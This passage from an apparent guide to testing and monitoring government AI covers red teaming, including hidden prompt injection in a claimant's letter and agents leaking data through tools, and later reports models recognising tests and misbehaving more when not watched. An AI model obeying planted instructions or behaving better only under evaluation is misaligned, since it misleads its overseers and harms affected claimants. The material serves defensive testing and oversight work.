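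Testers can measure neutrality with a version of the changed-identity test that swaps the political side. A tester asks a model for one essay supporting stricter gun laws and another supporting looser ones, then compares their length, quality and number of caveats, and checks whether the model refused either request. Anthropic published a test of this kind in November 2025 with 1,350 pairs of prompts. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94% of pairs and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%. Because Anthropic wrote the test and used one of its own models as the main grader, an agency would have good reason to repeat it with its own prompts and graders.

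This works well for disputes about values but badly where the evidence favours one side, because a model that defends both answers equally well is then neutral but not truthful. The two principles conflict until somebody decides which questions are open.

Supporters of the policy argue that the government shouldn't pay for models that sacrifice accuracy to an agenda. The order's main example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders, and few people would defend those images as accurate. The order also says the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market, so it applies only to models that agencies buy.

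The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected that the government should not insist on its preferred version of reality. The order's wording gives critics some support, since a neutral rule would not normally use one side's ideas as its only example of dogma. Suppliers may also find it hard to know what the order permits. If a company adjusted its model to describe women's care needs as fully as men's, it could cite the order for or against the change, because the order's objections cover both manipulating how the sexes are represented in a model's output and discriminating by sex.

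## Red teaming

Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail, leak information or misbehave, so that somebody can fix the weakness. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. Most of the tests described so far, by contrast, run ordinary cases through a system and count the errors. A red team has more time and usually more skill than the people who tried to jailbreak GOV.UK Chat during its pilots, and it records what worked.

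*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) advises government agencies to attack language models in this way, and calls it standard practice among the companies that make them. But those companies mostly test the model itself, and a department adds its own instructions, documents and filters. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which connecting a model to a document search, or slightly changing its standing instructions, made it less safe. The department therefore has to attack the finished tool as well.

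### From a list of harms to a retest

Suppose a department has a tool that summarises claimants' letters for caseworkers. The team first agrees what counts as harm, so that it doesn't argue about every result later. A summary that reveals another claimant's address is clearly harmful. A rude word matters less than it would in a public chatbot, since only staff see the summary. Goh and colleagues suggest splitting a category of harm only if the parts need different remedies, which keeps the list short enough to use.

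The team then chooses testers and decides how much to tell them. Testers who see only what a user sees learn what an outsider could do. Those who can also read the tool's instructions and logs usually find more in the same time, and they can stand in for an attacker with inside help. The testers should work on a copy of the system with invented claimants, so that a successful attack does not expose a real person.

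During the attack, testers follow up on anything odd. If the tool reveals one harmless detail of its instructions, they ask for more in the next attempt. They record the exact input, the full output and the version of the model. They also repeat each successful attack several times, because an attack that works once may not work again.

Somebody then has to grade the findings. Many reports may describe the same weakness, and some will be mistaken. The graders merge the duplicates and rate each weakness by how much harm it could do and how easily somebody could exploit it.

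The fix might be to give the model a new instruction, filter its output, or remove a permission. Removing a permission is the most dependable, because a tool that cannot send email will not leak a file by email, however somebody words the request.

The last step is a retest, which should include new variations of the attacks, since a fix may block only the wording that the testers reported. The retest also needs enough attacks to distinguish a real improvement from chance. For example, if 12 of 400 attacks worked before the fix and 4 of 400 worked afterwards, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time even if the fix had done nothing. The team should also repeat some ordinary requests to check that the tool has not started refusing them.

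### What red teams look for

The most familiar failure is harmful or biased text, such as dangerous medical advice or an insult to an ethnic group. Testers may ask for it directly, present the request as part of a story, or build up to it over several messages.

A second failure is leaked data. A chatbot may reveal its confidential instructions, or a search tool may show an employee a document they are not allowed to open. The weakness is often in the access controls around the model, so testers should log in as several kinds of user and request the same restricted file each time.

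Hidden instructions are harder to defend against. A language model receives both the user's request and the document it is working on as text, and it cannot always distinguish the user's instructions from instructions in the document. In the invented example, a claimant could add a line to a letter, in print too faint for a person to notice, telling the software to describe the case as urgent. The caseworker would see a normal letter and a misleading summary. The claimant would not need access to the tool, because the department enters the letter itself.

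If the tool is an agent, the same trick can lead to an action. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the case of an agent that answers politely while it sends data out through one of its tools. A tester who read only the answer would pass it. The book divides the testing of agents into five phases:

- Find out which tools the agent can really use, and compare them with the ones on its official list.
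- Push against its limits on authority, data, spending and time.
- Plant something in one step or session and see whether it causes harm in a later one.
- Send its tools malformed or extreme inputs.
- Attack the safeguards themselves, including the person who approves the agent's actions.

If the agent's records cannot explain how an attack worked, the book counts that as a second finding.

Singapore published a governance framework for agents in January 2026. According to *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), it lists five types of harm: erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, biased or unfair actions, data breaches and disruption to connected systems. A red team could start with this list but would need to make each item specific. For an agent that books appointments, "disruption" might mean cancelling every appointment in a clinic.

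### Experts, crowds and automated attacks

Security specialists know the existing attacks and can invent new ones, but they may not know the field in which a tool is used. An engineer might see nothing wrong with an answer about a drug dose that would alarm a nurse. At a workshop in August 2024, clinicians and computer scientists worked together to attack language models using realistic clinical questions. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025), an account of the workshop, argues that clinicians can identify weaknesses that developers without clinical training may not recognise.

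A crowd of testers brings more kinds of experience to red teaming. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three large exercises run by Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises AI evaluations. In autumn 2024 it worked with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on an online event open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser get facts wrong, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers. Thirty of the highest scorers then attacked office software from four companies or other owners at a security conference. In a third exercise, run with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, testers looked for cultural bias in nine countries and languages.

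Kennedy and colleagues think crowds can correct some faults of in-house red teams, which may know too much about the system, rely on the developer's own list of harms, or have members who are too alike. That is plausible, especially for bias, because a tester may not recognize an insult in a language they don't speak. But several of the authors helped to run the exercises, and their short account doesn't count successful attacks or compare the crowd with a team of experts given the same hours. It shows that a government can recruit a crowd, but not how much more the crowd finds than experts would.

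Automated red teaming uses software to send the attacks, and often one language model to write them and another to grade the answers. It can try thousands of variations overnight and repeat them after every update. It is weaker at spotting harms that nobody has described to it, and any mistakes by the grading model affect every result. A department could sensibly have experts and users find new weaknesses first, then automate variations on what they found.

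### The US exercise on military medicine

The best-known government exercise of this kind tested language models for two possible uses in US military medicine: summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions as a chatbot. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office ran it with the military health service, and Humane Intelligence organised the attacks. The Defense Health Agency's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025) dates the exercise to autumn 2024.

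The Department of Defense's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* (2 January 2025) reports that over 200 people, including clinicians and healthcare analysts, compared three popular language models and produced more than 800 findings of possible weaknesses and biases. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which sponsored the pilot, had held an earlier crowdsourced exercise in spring 2024 that paid a bounty.

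Some of the design is good. The participants were close to the people who might one day use the tools, and they wrote realistic but fictional cases, which protected patients. A spokesperson explained in DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare* (2025) that the organisers also hid the models' identities, so nobody could go easier on a familiar brand. However, the participants chose to take part, and clinicians who already distrusted AI or were keen on it may have been more likely to volunteer.

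The published results contain little detail. The spokesperson said the findings included demographic bias, but would not say much more. The department did not name the three models even after the exercise, when hiding their names no longer protected the test, so other hospital systems could not use the results to avoid the worst one.

The 800 findings come to about four per participant, but the department did not say how many attempts they made, so the share that led to a finding is unknown. If each person tried 20 prompts, it was roughly one in five. If each tried 200, it was one in fifty. Neither figure would give the failure rate in ordinary use, because the participants were trying to cause failures. The total may also include the same weakness reported several times.

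As of January 2025, the department planned to turn the findings into benchmark datasets, which are fixed sets of test questions, and use them to judge future suppliers and tools. This could be the most valuable result, since every later product would be tested for a weakness that one doctor found in 2024. The office was also writing a playbook to help other parts of the department run their own exercises, and the department expected the findings to shape its policies on generative AI. It is unclear whether the datasets or the playbook were published, or whether either led the department to turn down a product.

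### Singapore's tests of its own chatbots

Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) has explained its method in much more detail. Goh and colleagues at the agency tested two chatbots that it was preparing for the public.

They began with three categories of harm. The first was undesirable content, such as hate, insults and encouragement of self-harm. The second was specialised advice on law, money or medicine, because people may trust a government chatbot more than they should. The third was political content, which could make the civil service look partisan. Teams can switch off a category that does not suit their tool, so a team building a chatbot to teach biology could skip the medical tests.

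Next they wrote 1,600 basic prompts, some in Singlish, the local form of English, because a model trained mostly on Western text may miss a Singlish insult. They combined these with known attack methods to make 33,600 harder prompts, 21 for each basic one. Software sent the prompts to the complete chatbot, including its filters and documents, and a language model judged whether each reply was a refusal. The safety score was the share of safe replies.

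This is automated testing of known attacks, not a search for new ones. Goh and colleagues limit its scope to simple or common attacks by "an average or reasonably knowledgeable user". The 33,600 prompts include 21 versions of each request, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent prompts would. If a chatbot resisted 33,600 independent prompts, its failure rate would probably be below 0.01%. But if it treated all versions of a request alike, the test would be equivalent to only 1,600 trials, and the limit, by the sample-size rule for clean results, would be about 0.2%.

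Using refusal as a sign of safety also has drawbacks. The sample prompts include one from somebody who has received a legal letter and wants to know what to do, and another from somebody asking how US tariffs will affect them. Many people would ask a government chatbot such questions in good faith, but a chatbot that refused them all would get a high score. A bare refusal could also harm a person thinking about suicide. Goh and colleagues note that the score does not measure usefulness, and that a department must test usefulness separately.

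They report that the tests revealed risks early enough for the developers to deal with them before release, and that the people responsible for the chatbots became more confident. They give no scores, so readers cannot tell how often the attacks worked before or after the fixes. They also advise checking the automated judge against human graders, but do not report how often their own judge agreed with humans. GovTech later developed two shared platforms, Litmus for testing and Sentinel for filters, so that each team would not have to build its own.

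*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents a GovTech framework for AI agents that starts from what an agent can do, such as running code, using the internet or changing files. It links each source of risk to particular failures and to controls. That would help a red team decide where to begin, because an agent that can only read files needs different attacks from one that can delete them.

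It is unclear how much of this Singapore's agencies must do. Their obligations are in an internal manual that the government has not fully published, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

### Many tries at a small chance

A low success rate can give false comfort, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

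1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, because the chance that it fails every time is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

| Attempts | Works 1% of the time | Works 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 39% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

If an attack becomes ten times less likely to work, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. That may stop a person typing by hand, but it will hardly slow down a program. Even the clean result for GOV.UK Chat was compatible with a true success rate of 0.6%, which would give an attacker a 45% chance of getting through in 100 attempts.

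The independence assumption matters because a success rate of 1% could mean that every attack works one time in a hundred, or that one attack in a hundred always works and the rest never do. In the second case, repeating a randomly chosen attack 100 times still gives only a 1% chance of success, while trying each of the 100 attacks once is certain to succeed. Red teams therefore need to report both how many different attacks they tried and how often they repeated each one.

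A department can also limit how many attempts an attacker gets. Suppose an attack works 1% of the time, and the department notices 5% of failed attempts and blocks the account immediately. The attacker's chance of succeeding within 100 attempts falls from 63% to about 17%. Blocking accounts works much less well if the attacker can open another one, as on most public chatbots, or can send documents containing hidden instructions under many names.

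How much a single successful attack matters depends on the harm. Leaking one case file is more serious than showing an offensive sentence to the person who worked hard to provoke it, because the leak cannot be undone, while the sentence is mainly an embarrassment.

### Attacking the network instead

"Red teaming" also has an older meaning in government. Security staff or contractors try to break into a department's computer network, perhaps by stealing a password or exploiting a server that nobody has updated. This tests access controls, intrusion detection and staff. It would not normally test whether a summarising tool obeys an instruction in a claimant's letter, because the letter arrives through the normal channel and need not break any access rule. Passing one kind of test therefore doesn't show that a department would pass the other.

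An exchange in the UK Parliament shows how easily the two are confused. In May 2026 an MP asked whether the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had assessed the use of requirements for independent security assurance and red-team testing when public bodies buy AI systems. The minister Ian Murray replied on 11 June, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes his reply that the government had "conducted a programme of independent red teaming of critical government assets".

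The answer does not say whether any of those assets was an AI system, or whether the department had made the assessment. Murray mentioned the programme alongside GovAssure, a scheme for checking the cyber security of the government's most critical systems, which suggests that it involved red teaming of networks. The answer does say that the UK had helped to write EN 304 223, a European standard that sets baseline security requirements for AI systems, and that the government was considering more specific assurance for products. But setting baseline requirements is different from attacking a particular tool to test it, and the answer cites no red teaming of an AI tool.

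The much-reported search that found over 1,300 flaws in government software was also about ordinary cyber security, though AI did much of the work. In the first pilot, staff from nine government organisations used AI models to scan published government code for a month. They made 407 findings and spent £13,000 on the models, according to the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*. That is about £32 per finding, excluding staff time. One team put each possible flaw through six stages, in which later AI agents challenged the conclusions of earlier ones, and a person then checked the result.

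*AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* (Chapman, 2026) reports 1,352 findings from two pilots, in 548 collections of code across 18 departments. The total probably includes the 407. The government said it had fixed all the critical flaws and found no sign that anyone had exploited them, and it allocated £24 million to extend the work. It has not published a breakdown by severity or department. That makes the total hard to interpret, especially as the Coordination Centre found in the first pilot that other safeguards already covered some of the weaknesses.

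These pilots used AI to test code. A scan like this might find a missing login check in the software around a chatbot, but it would not reveal whether the chatbot gives dangerous advice. Red teams that test code and those that test AI systems can both learn from the pilots that AI can generate possible findings far faster than people can check them. A department that automates its attacks will mostly get a longer queue of findings unless it also adds people to grade and fix them.

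### What "independent" requires

The minister called the UK programme independent without saying who carried it out. "Independent" can cover quite different arrangements. NIST's *Measure*, part of US guidance that NIST is now updating, accepts both outside assessors and internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. It also suggests using separate testing teams and checking that they have enough independence, standing and resources.

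By that standard, a colleague from the next office could qualify, which may be enough for a tool that drafts meeting notes. For a tool that affects people's benefits, the tester should also have no responsibility for delivering it. A tester whose manager has promised ministers a March launch will find it harder to report a serious weakness in February, even if they wrote none of the code.

Hiring an outside firm solves only part of this. If the project team chooses the firm, lists the harms, limits the hours and edits the report, the firm may find only what the team expected. A firm that wants more work also has a reason to go easy on the team. Testers who earn a bounty for each finding have a reason to report trivial ones. It helps if somebody outside the project sets the scope and receives the full report at the same time as the team. Testing a bought product also requires a contract that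 allows the testers to attack it.

The US medical exercise was fairly independent, since an outside organisation ran it and the participants came from the health services rather than the companies that made the models. The department still controlled what the public learned. GovTech's tests are closer to internal testing, because the testers and the chatbots belonged to the same agency. The results may still be accurate, but readers have to take more on trust when the agency publishes no scores.

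### What a red team can miss

A department cannot calculate a tool's failure rate from a red team's findings, because the testers look where they expect trouble. A tool with 40 findings may be worse than one with 10, or it may have had better testers. To estimate how often a tool fails in normal use, a department needs a random sample of that use.

Two teams working separately can give a rough idea of how many weaknesses remain to be found. Suppose the first team finds 40 weaknesses and the second finds 30, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If the 30 it found are also 30% of all the weaknesses, there are about 100 in total. Together the teams found 58, which leaves about 42. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy weaknesses, which increases the overlap.

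A clean result covers only the attacks the team tried, and Goh and colleagues warn that even a perfect score does not mean zero risk. They add that a poor score need not rule out a launch, because measures such as requiring users to log in can make attacks less likely. This is reasonable for rude or silly output, but it is a poor argument if the weakness would let an employee read everybody's medical records, because that employee can log in.

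### Models that recognise a test

Some language models can also distinguish tests from real use. Needham and colleagues measured this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from both. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. Models have become much more capable since then, so a department should assume that current ones are at least as good at this.

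A model that recognises a safety test may behave better during it than it would in actual use. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked during safety tests that it seemed to be in one. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to this suspicion, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

Suppose an agent misuses its permissions in 1% of tasks that it recognises as tests and in 5% of all others. If it recognises half of the red team's tasks, the team will measure a misuse rate of 3%, but the rate in real work will be 5%. Adding more test tasks will make the 3% estimate more precise but will not bring it closer to 5%.

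Artificial test settings are probably a bigger problem for agents than for simple chatbots. A person who tricks a chatbot into an insult has shown that it can produce one, whether or not it detected the test. With an agent, the concern is often how it behaves when nobody is attacking it or watching closely, and an artificial setting can change that behavior. Invented names, empty mailboxes and a file that looks too tempting may all reveal that the setting is a test.

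Testers can make the setting more realistic by using the live interface, case files as messy as real ones, and tasks copied from real work with the personal details changed. Privacy limits how realistic a test can be, and the fictional patients in the US exercise were a sensible choice even if a model might have recognised them as fictional. Testers can also check the model's written reasoning, where the supplier makes it available, for suggestions that the task may be a test. A model may recognise a test without this appearing in its reasoning, so the department also needs to compare the agent's behaviour under test with records of its real work.

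## Monitoring after launch

A test result shows only how a system performed on the day of the test. After launch, claimants change, fraudsters adapt, Parliament rewrites the rules and suppliers replace their models, so a department has to keep measuring how the system performs. Records from live use also show how an AI agent behaves in real work, which a red team can only approximate.

### From a log to a decision

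Monitoring starts with a log that records each case's inputs, output, time and model version, and later what staff decided. Without the version, nobody can tell whether a run of odd results began with an update. Logs contain personal data, so the department also has to limit who can read them and decide when to delete them.

The team then compares recent cases with a baseline. The UK's cross-government framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, suggests using the training data as the baseline for recent inputs. *Beyond the Questionnaire* (Chakraborty, 2026), a concept paper on assurance in UK government, proposes recording a new baseline in the first weeks of live use. The choice of baseline matters if the training data never resembled real cases. Amsterdam trained Smart Check mostly on applications that deserved investigation, so a comparison with the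 training data would probably have raised an alarm on the first day. With a baseline from the first weeks of the pilot, the mismatch would have looked normal.

An alert goes off when the difference passes a set limit. In the invented example from earlier sections, a model flags 500 of 10,000 requests. If those are one month's requests, the monthly count would usually vary between about 457 and 543 by chance alone. An alert set at those limits would give a false alarm about once every 20 months. A team watching 40 such measures would get about two false alarms a month, and might soon stop reading the alerts.

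Whoever investigates should start with the dull explanations, such as a redesigned form that leaves a field blank. The remedy depends on the cause:

- If a data feed is broken, the team should repair it. Retraining on the faulty data would build the fault into the model.
- If the claimants really have changed, the team can retrain the model on recent cases.
- If the model fails on one type of case, the department can restrict it to the others.
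- If none of this works, or the harm is serious, staff should switch the model off and use the fallback.

The UK government guidance *AI governance* says departments should be able to withdraw an update and return to an earlier version. This works well after a bad update, but it won't help if the model is out of date, because the earlier version is even older. CDDO's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* suggests real-time alerts when performance differs from the results of pre-launch tests. Such alerts are realistic for response times and the share of cases flagged, but much harder for accuracy, because the right answer may not be known for months.

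### The UK framework's measures

The framework gives examples of what to measure on a live system. A few come from its operational readiness phase, because the team has to build a way to measure them before launch.

| Measure | What the team tracks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Data drift | Distance between recent inputs and the training data | A change in what the right answer is |
| Model drift | Changes in the model's outputs, such as the share of cases it accepts | Changes that cancel each other out |
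| Incidents | Number per month or quarter, and the time taken to detect and resolve them | Incidents that nobody detected |
| Repeat tests | Share of the test suite passed after each update | Faults that the suite doesn't cover |
| Yearly audit | Fairness, documentation and new risks | Faults that come and go between audits |
| Refresh frequency | Whether the team retrains the model on schedule | Poor data used in the retraining |
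| Override rate | Share of outputs that staff replace with their own decision | Errors that staff accept |
| Undo request rate | Share of decisions later reversed | Errors that nobody challenges |
| Mean time to shutdown | Time from starting a shutdown to full stop | Time taken to repair the harm |

The framework also calls for a retirement plan, so that personal data is archived or deleted and no forgotten model keeps running. It sets no general limits for these measures.

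A system can pass all its other checks and still not be worth running. *Key AI Practices Could Help Address Challenges* (Harris, 2025), testimony from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), includes a regular check on whether a system is still useful as laws, goals and working conditions change. For example, a fraud model could stop being useful if the type of fraud it detects has mostly stopped.

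### Two kinds of drift

Drift can be a change in the inputs or in the right answer for a given input. The table shows a hypothetical model that flags every request for a large advance. Each cell gives the share of all requests and, in brackets, how many of those are fraudulent.

| | At launch | Inputs change | Right answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small advances | 50% (1% fraud) | 40% (1% fraud) | 50% (3% fraud) |
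| Medium advances | 30% (2% fraud) | 30% (2% fraud) | 30% (2% fraud) |
| Large advances | 20% (5% fraud) | 30% (5% fraud) | 20% (1% fraud) |
| Precision | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| Recall | 48% | 60% | 9% |

In the middle column, more people ask for large advances, perhaps because rents have gone up. A large request is as likely to be fraudulent as before, so the model still works, but caseworkers have 50% more cases to review. In the last column, fraudsters have noticed that large requests attract attention and now ask for small sums. The mix of requests looks exactly as it did at launch, so a team that monitored only the inputs would not notice that the model now misses 91% of the fraud.

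Governments have an advantage in monitoring because they often know in advance when the right answer will change. If Parliament raises an income limit from 6 April, a chatbot that was correct on 5 April can be wrong the next day. The reference answers in its test suite can also go out of date, and a team that forgets to update them will mark the old answer as correct.

### The population stability index

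Teams monitor inputs mainly because the data is available immediately. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of research and industry writing, notes that measuring accuracy or precision requires labelled data, meaning cases with a known right answer.

A common measure of input drift is the population stability index (PSI), which banks use to check whether today's borrowers still resemble the people on whom they built a credit score. The analyst divides an input into bands and compares each band's current share, *c*, with its baseline share, *b*:

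PSI = sum over all bands of (*c* − *b*) × ln(*c* ÷ *b*)

For the change in the mix of advances from 50/30/20 to 40/30/30:

- Small: (0.40 − 0.50) × ln(0.40 ÷ 0.50) = 0.022
- Medium: (0.30 − 0.30) × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.30) = 0
- Large: (0.30 − 0.20) × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20) = 0.041

The total is about 0.063. A band adds to the index whether its share rises or falls, so the changes can't cancel out. The separate terms also show where the change is, and about two thirds of the total comes from large advances.

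The usual rule of thumb is that a PSI below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 means moderate change, and a higher value means action is needed. The example counts as "little change" under this rule, even though the caseworkers' queue has grown by half. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper threshold at 0.2, so it would class a PSI of 0.22 as significant, while the usual rule would class it as moderate.

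These levels are conventions. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, observed that people use them without reference to how often they raise false alarms or miss real changes. Both depend heavily on the sample size. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, builds on a test that takes this into account. If the baseline has *n* cases, the current sample has *m*, and nothing has really changed, then

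*nm* ÷ (*n* + *m*) × PSI

approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of bands. With three bands, chance alone would push this value above 5.99 only 5% of the time. If each sample in the example had 100 requests, the value would be 3.1, and the shift could easily be chance. With 1,000 requests in each it would be 31, which is strong evidence of a real change. The PSI is 0.063 in both cases.

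With ten bands and 100 cases in each sample, a PSI above 0.10 would occur by chance roughly five times in six. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) reports the same problem in banking, where fixed thresholds indicate that a new model is needed too often in small samples and not often enough in large ones.

Like a gap between groups, a change can be statistically significant but trivial. With a million requests in each sample, the calibrated test would detect a PSI of 0.00002, so the team also has to look at practical effects such as the number of extra referrals.

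Ba also warns against treating the baseline as exact when it is a sample. With five bands and two samples of equal size, that mistake raises the rate of false alarms from 5% to about 31%. The PSI also cannot be calculated if a band is empty in one sample, for example when a new visa type appears, because the formula then divides by zero or takes the logarithm of zero. Ba recommends a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which can handle empty bands.

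### Learning only about the cases staff investigate

A department can measure its model's inputs every day, but it usually learns the true outcome only for cases that somebody investigates. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes this as a problem of selective labels and gives the example of bail, where a court can find out whether a defendant reoffends on bail only if the judge releases them. With a fraud model, the low-risk cases are instead the ones with unknown outcomes, because staff check the high-risk cases and pay the rest.

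A model can then appear to confirm its own past choices. In another invented example, half of 10,000 monthly requests come from people with a new bank account. Their fraud rate is 4%, compared with 1% for everyone else, so the model sends 500 of their requests to caseworkers, who find 20 frauds. Fraudsters then learn to use older accounts, and the fraud rate falls to 2% for new accounts and rises to 6% for old ones. Caseworkers check another 500 requests from people with new accounts and find 10 frauds.

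Detected fraud has halved in the department's records, but actual fraud has risen from 250 to 400 cases a month. Retraining could make matters worse. Every fraud in the recent data involves a new account, because staff checked only new accounts. If the team treats unchecked requests as honest, old accounts will appear to have no fraud. The fall in precision from 4% to 2% suggests that something has changed, but it doesn't show where the fraud went.

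### Checking cases the model did not flag

Staff can fix this by checking some unflagged cases at random. If they used 100 of their 500 checks this way, they would find about four frauds a month among those cases, three of them involving old accounts. Within a few months the pattern would be clear, and the team would have suitable cases for retraining.

While the model is working well, random checks find much less fraud than checks on flagged requests. In the example from the first section, 24% of flagged requests were fraudulent, compared with less than 1% of unflagged ones. If the department moved 100 checks from flagged to random requests, it would miss about 24 frauds and find about one, though it would miss fewer if staff dropped the flagged requests with the lowest scores. The random checks would also delay payments to about 99 honest people so that the department could measure its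 model.

Measuring recall well takes many such checks. In that example, 500 random checks could only place recall between 38% and 85%. If staff repeated them every month for 15 months, the 7,500 checks would narrow the range to about 55% to 67%. By then, however, some of the data would be more than a year old, and the average could hide a recent decline.

Staff can also check some kinds of request more often than others, as long as the team records each request's chance of being picked. Of the 9,500 unflagged requests, staff might check half of the 500 that scored just below the threshold and one in 36 of the other 9,000, which makes 500 checks again. Each fraud found near the threshold then counts as two, and each found elsewhere counts as 36. If staff find ten frauds near the threshold and two elsewhere, the estimate is 20 + 72 = 92 missed frauds. This method catches more fraud than a purely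 random sample would, but most of the estimate depends on two cases.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long audited some tax returns at random. It picks about 15,000 a year, within groups based on income and tax credits, and examines them almost line by line, according to Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*. The IRS uses the results to estimate how much tax people underreport and to train a model that helps choose other returns for audit. It doesn't train the model on audits the model helped to choose, so the model's earlier choices don't shape its training data. Critics object that random audits burden people who have paid the right tax. The number of these audits has been falling.

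Henderson and colleagues tested whether the IRS could combine the two kinds of audit, using its random audits from 2006 to 2014 as a stand-in for all taxpayers. Auditing only the returns with the highest predicted underpayment brought in plenty of money but gave badly biased estimates of total underpayment. Even a small share of random picks greatly reduced the bias. To remove it, they gave each return a known chance of selection and weighted the results to match, as in the example above. This method found about as much unpaid tax as the others, but its estimates varied more. The study replayed past audits, so it doesn't show how taxpayers would respond if the IRS changed its methods.

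The DWP's random control group serves a similar purpose, since it lets the department compare the model with random selection. In 2024–25 the model was about three times as effective as random selection at finding fraud. Tracking this ratio each year would be a good test for drift. If fraudsters learned to avoid the model's flags, the ratio would fall towards one, the point at which the model is no better than random selection.

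### Watching a tool that writes

Answers from a chatbot or summariser can't be checked against a later outcome, such as a confirmed fraud, so staff have to grade a sample of live answers, ideally with the same marking guide as before launch. The sample size limits how small a change in accuracy they can detect. If accuracy drops from 90% to 85% between one month and the next, a department that grades 200 answers a month has about a one in three chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Grading about 700 a month would raise that chance to 80%. Reviewers may also want to look more closely at risky topics, but they should report those results separately, since mixing them with the random sample would distort the overall accuracy rate.

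User reports cost less and can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. But they are a poor measure of how often a tool fails, because people report only the failures they notice. Users will probably complain about a rude answer, but they won't report a summary that leaves out an allergy unless they already know about the allergy. The number of reports can also fall because people have stopped using the tool or given up on reporting.

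When a supplier changes the model, the team should rerun the whole test suite. In the framework's example, the team does this after each monthly update, and 98% of the tests pass. How serious the failures are depends on which tests make up the other 2%. Overall accuracy can also rise while some answers get worse. If a new version corrects 25 of 500 answers but gets 20 wrong that used to be right, accuracy rises by one percentage point, but the people who ask those 20 questions are worse off. The team should therefore compare the versions answer by answer.

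*Evaluate*, part of the Australian government's technical standard for AI, warns that a system that keeps learning in use will change its behaviour without a formal update, and tells teams to ask the supplier whether theirs keeps learning. A department can also ask the system the same small set of questions every day. If the answers shift noticeably when the department's own staff have changed nothing, the supplier has probably changed the system.

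### What override rates show

The framework suggests that a high override rate may mean that the model performs badly or that staff don't trust it. A low rate is just as ambiguous. Take a tool that recommends a decision in 1,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong:

| | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 80 | 20 | 10% |
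| Office B | 20 | 80 | 10% |
| Office C | 10 | 5 | 1.5% |

All three offices use the same tool. Office A catches most of the tool's errors. Office B overrides the tool just as often but makes the decisions worse overall. Office C's staff accept nearly everything, including 90 of the 100 errors, which makes their tool look like the best of the three.

To tell these offices apart, a second person can review a sample of both accepted and overridden cases without seeing the recommendation. A department could also put known errors into a training exercise and count how many of them staff catch. DWP caseworkers don't see the advances model's score, so their decisions are better evidence about the model than an override rate would be.

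The framework warns that staff may lose the skills they need to check the system or take over when it fails. This loss of skill can also make the rate fall over time. If staff sometimes decided cases without the tool, they would keep in practice, and the department would get independent decisions to compare with the tool's.

### Clinical chat tools at Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans. It lets clinical staff use two general chat tools with patient information: VA GPT, which it built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Staff enter clinical details and an instruction, and can copy the result into a patient's health record.

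In January 2026 the VA Office of Inspector General warned in its *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* that the department's health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI, so it had no feedback loop to reveal patterns and make the tools safer. Two teams, one with three staff, collaborated informally to lead the work on AI. They hadn't coordinated with the department's National Center for Patient Safety when they introduced the tools for clinical use.

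The VA Office of Inspector General's full report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (June 2026), found that the department couldn't measure how widely staff used the tools for clinical work. A collection of 135 instructions that staff had shared with each other gave some idea. Of these, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summaries.

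The inspectors then searched the system in which staff report medical errors and near misses. It receives about 180,000 reports a year, and none mentioned AI. This is weak evidence of safety, because the system had no category for AI, and a safety manager might file a case under what happened to the patient without knowing that a chat tool had played a part. The department also could not identify which records staff had written with AI, so if someone discovered a serious fault in a tool, nobody could find the affected notes.

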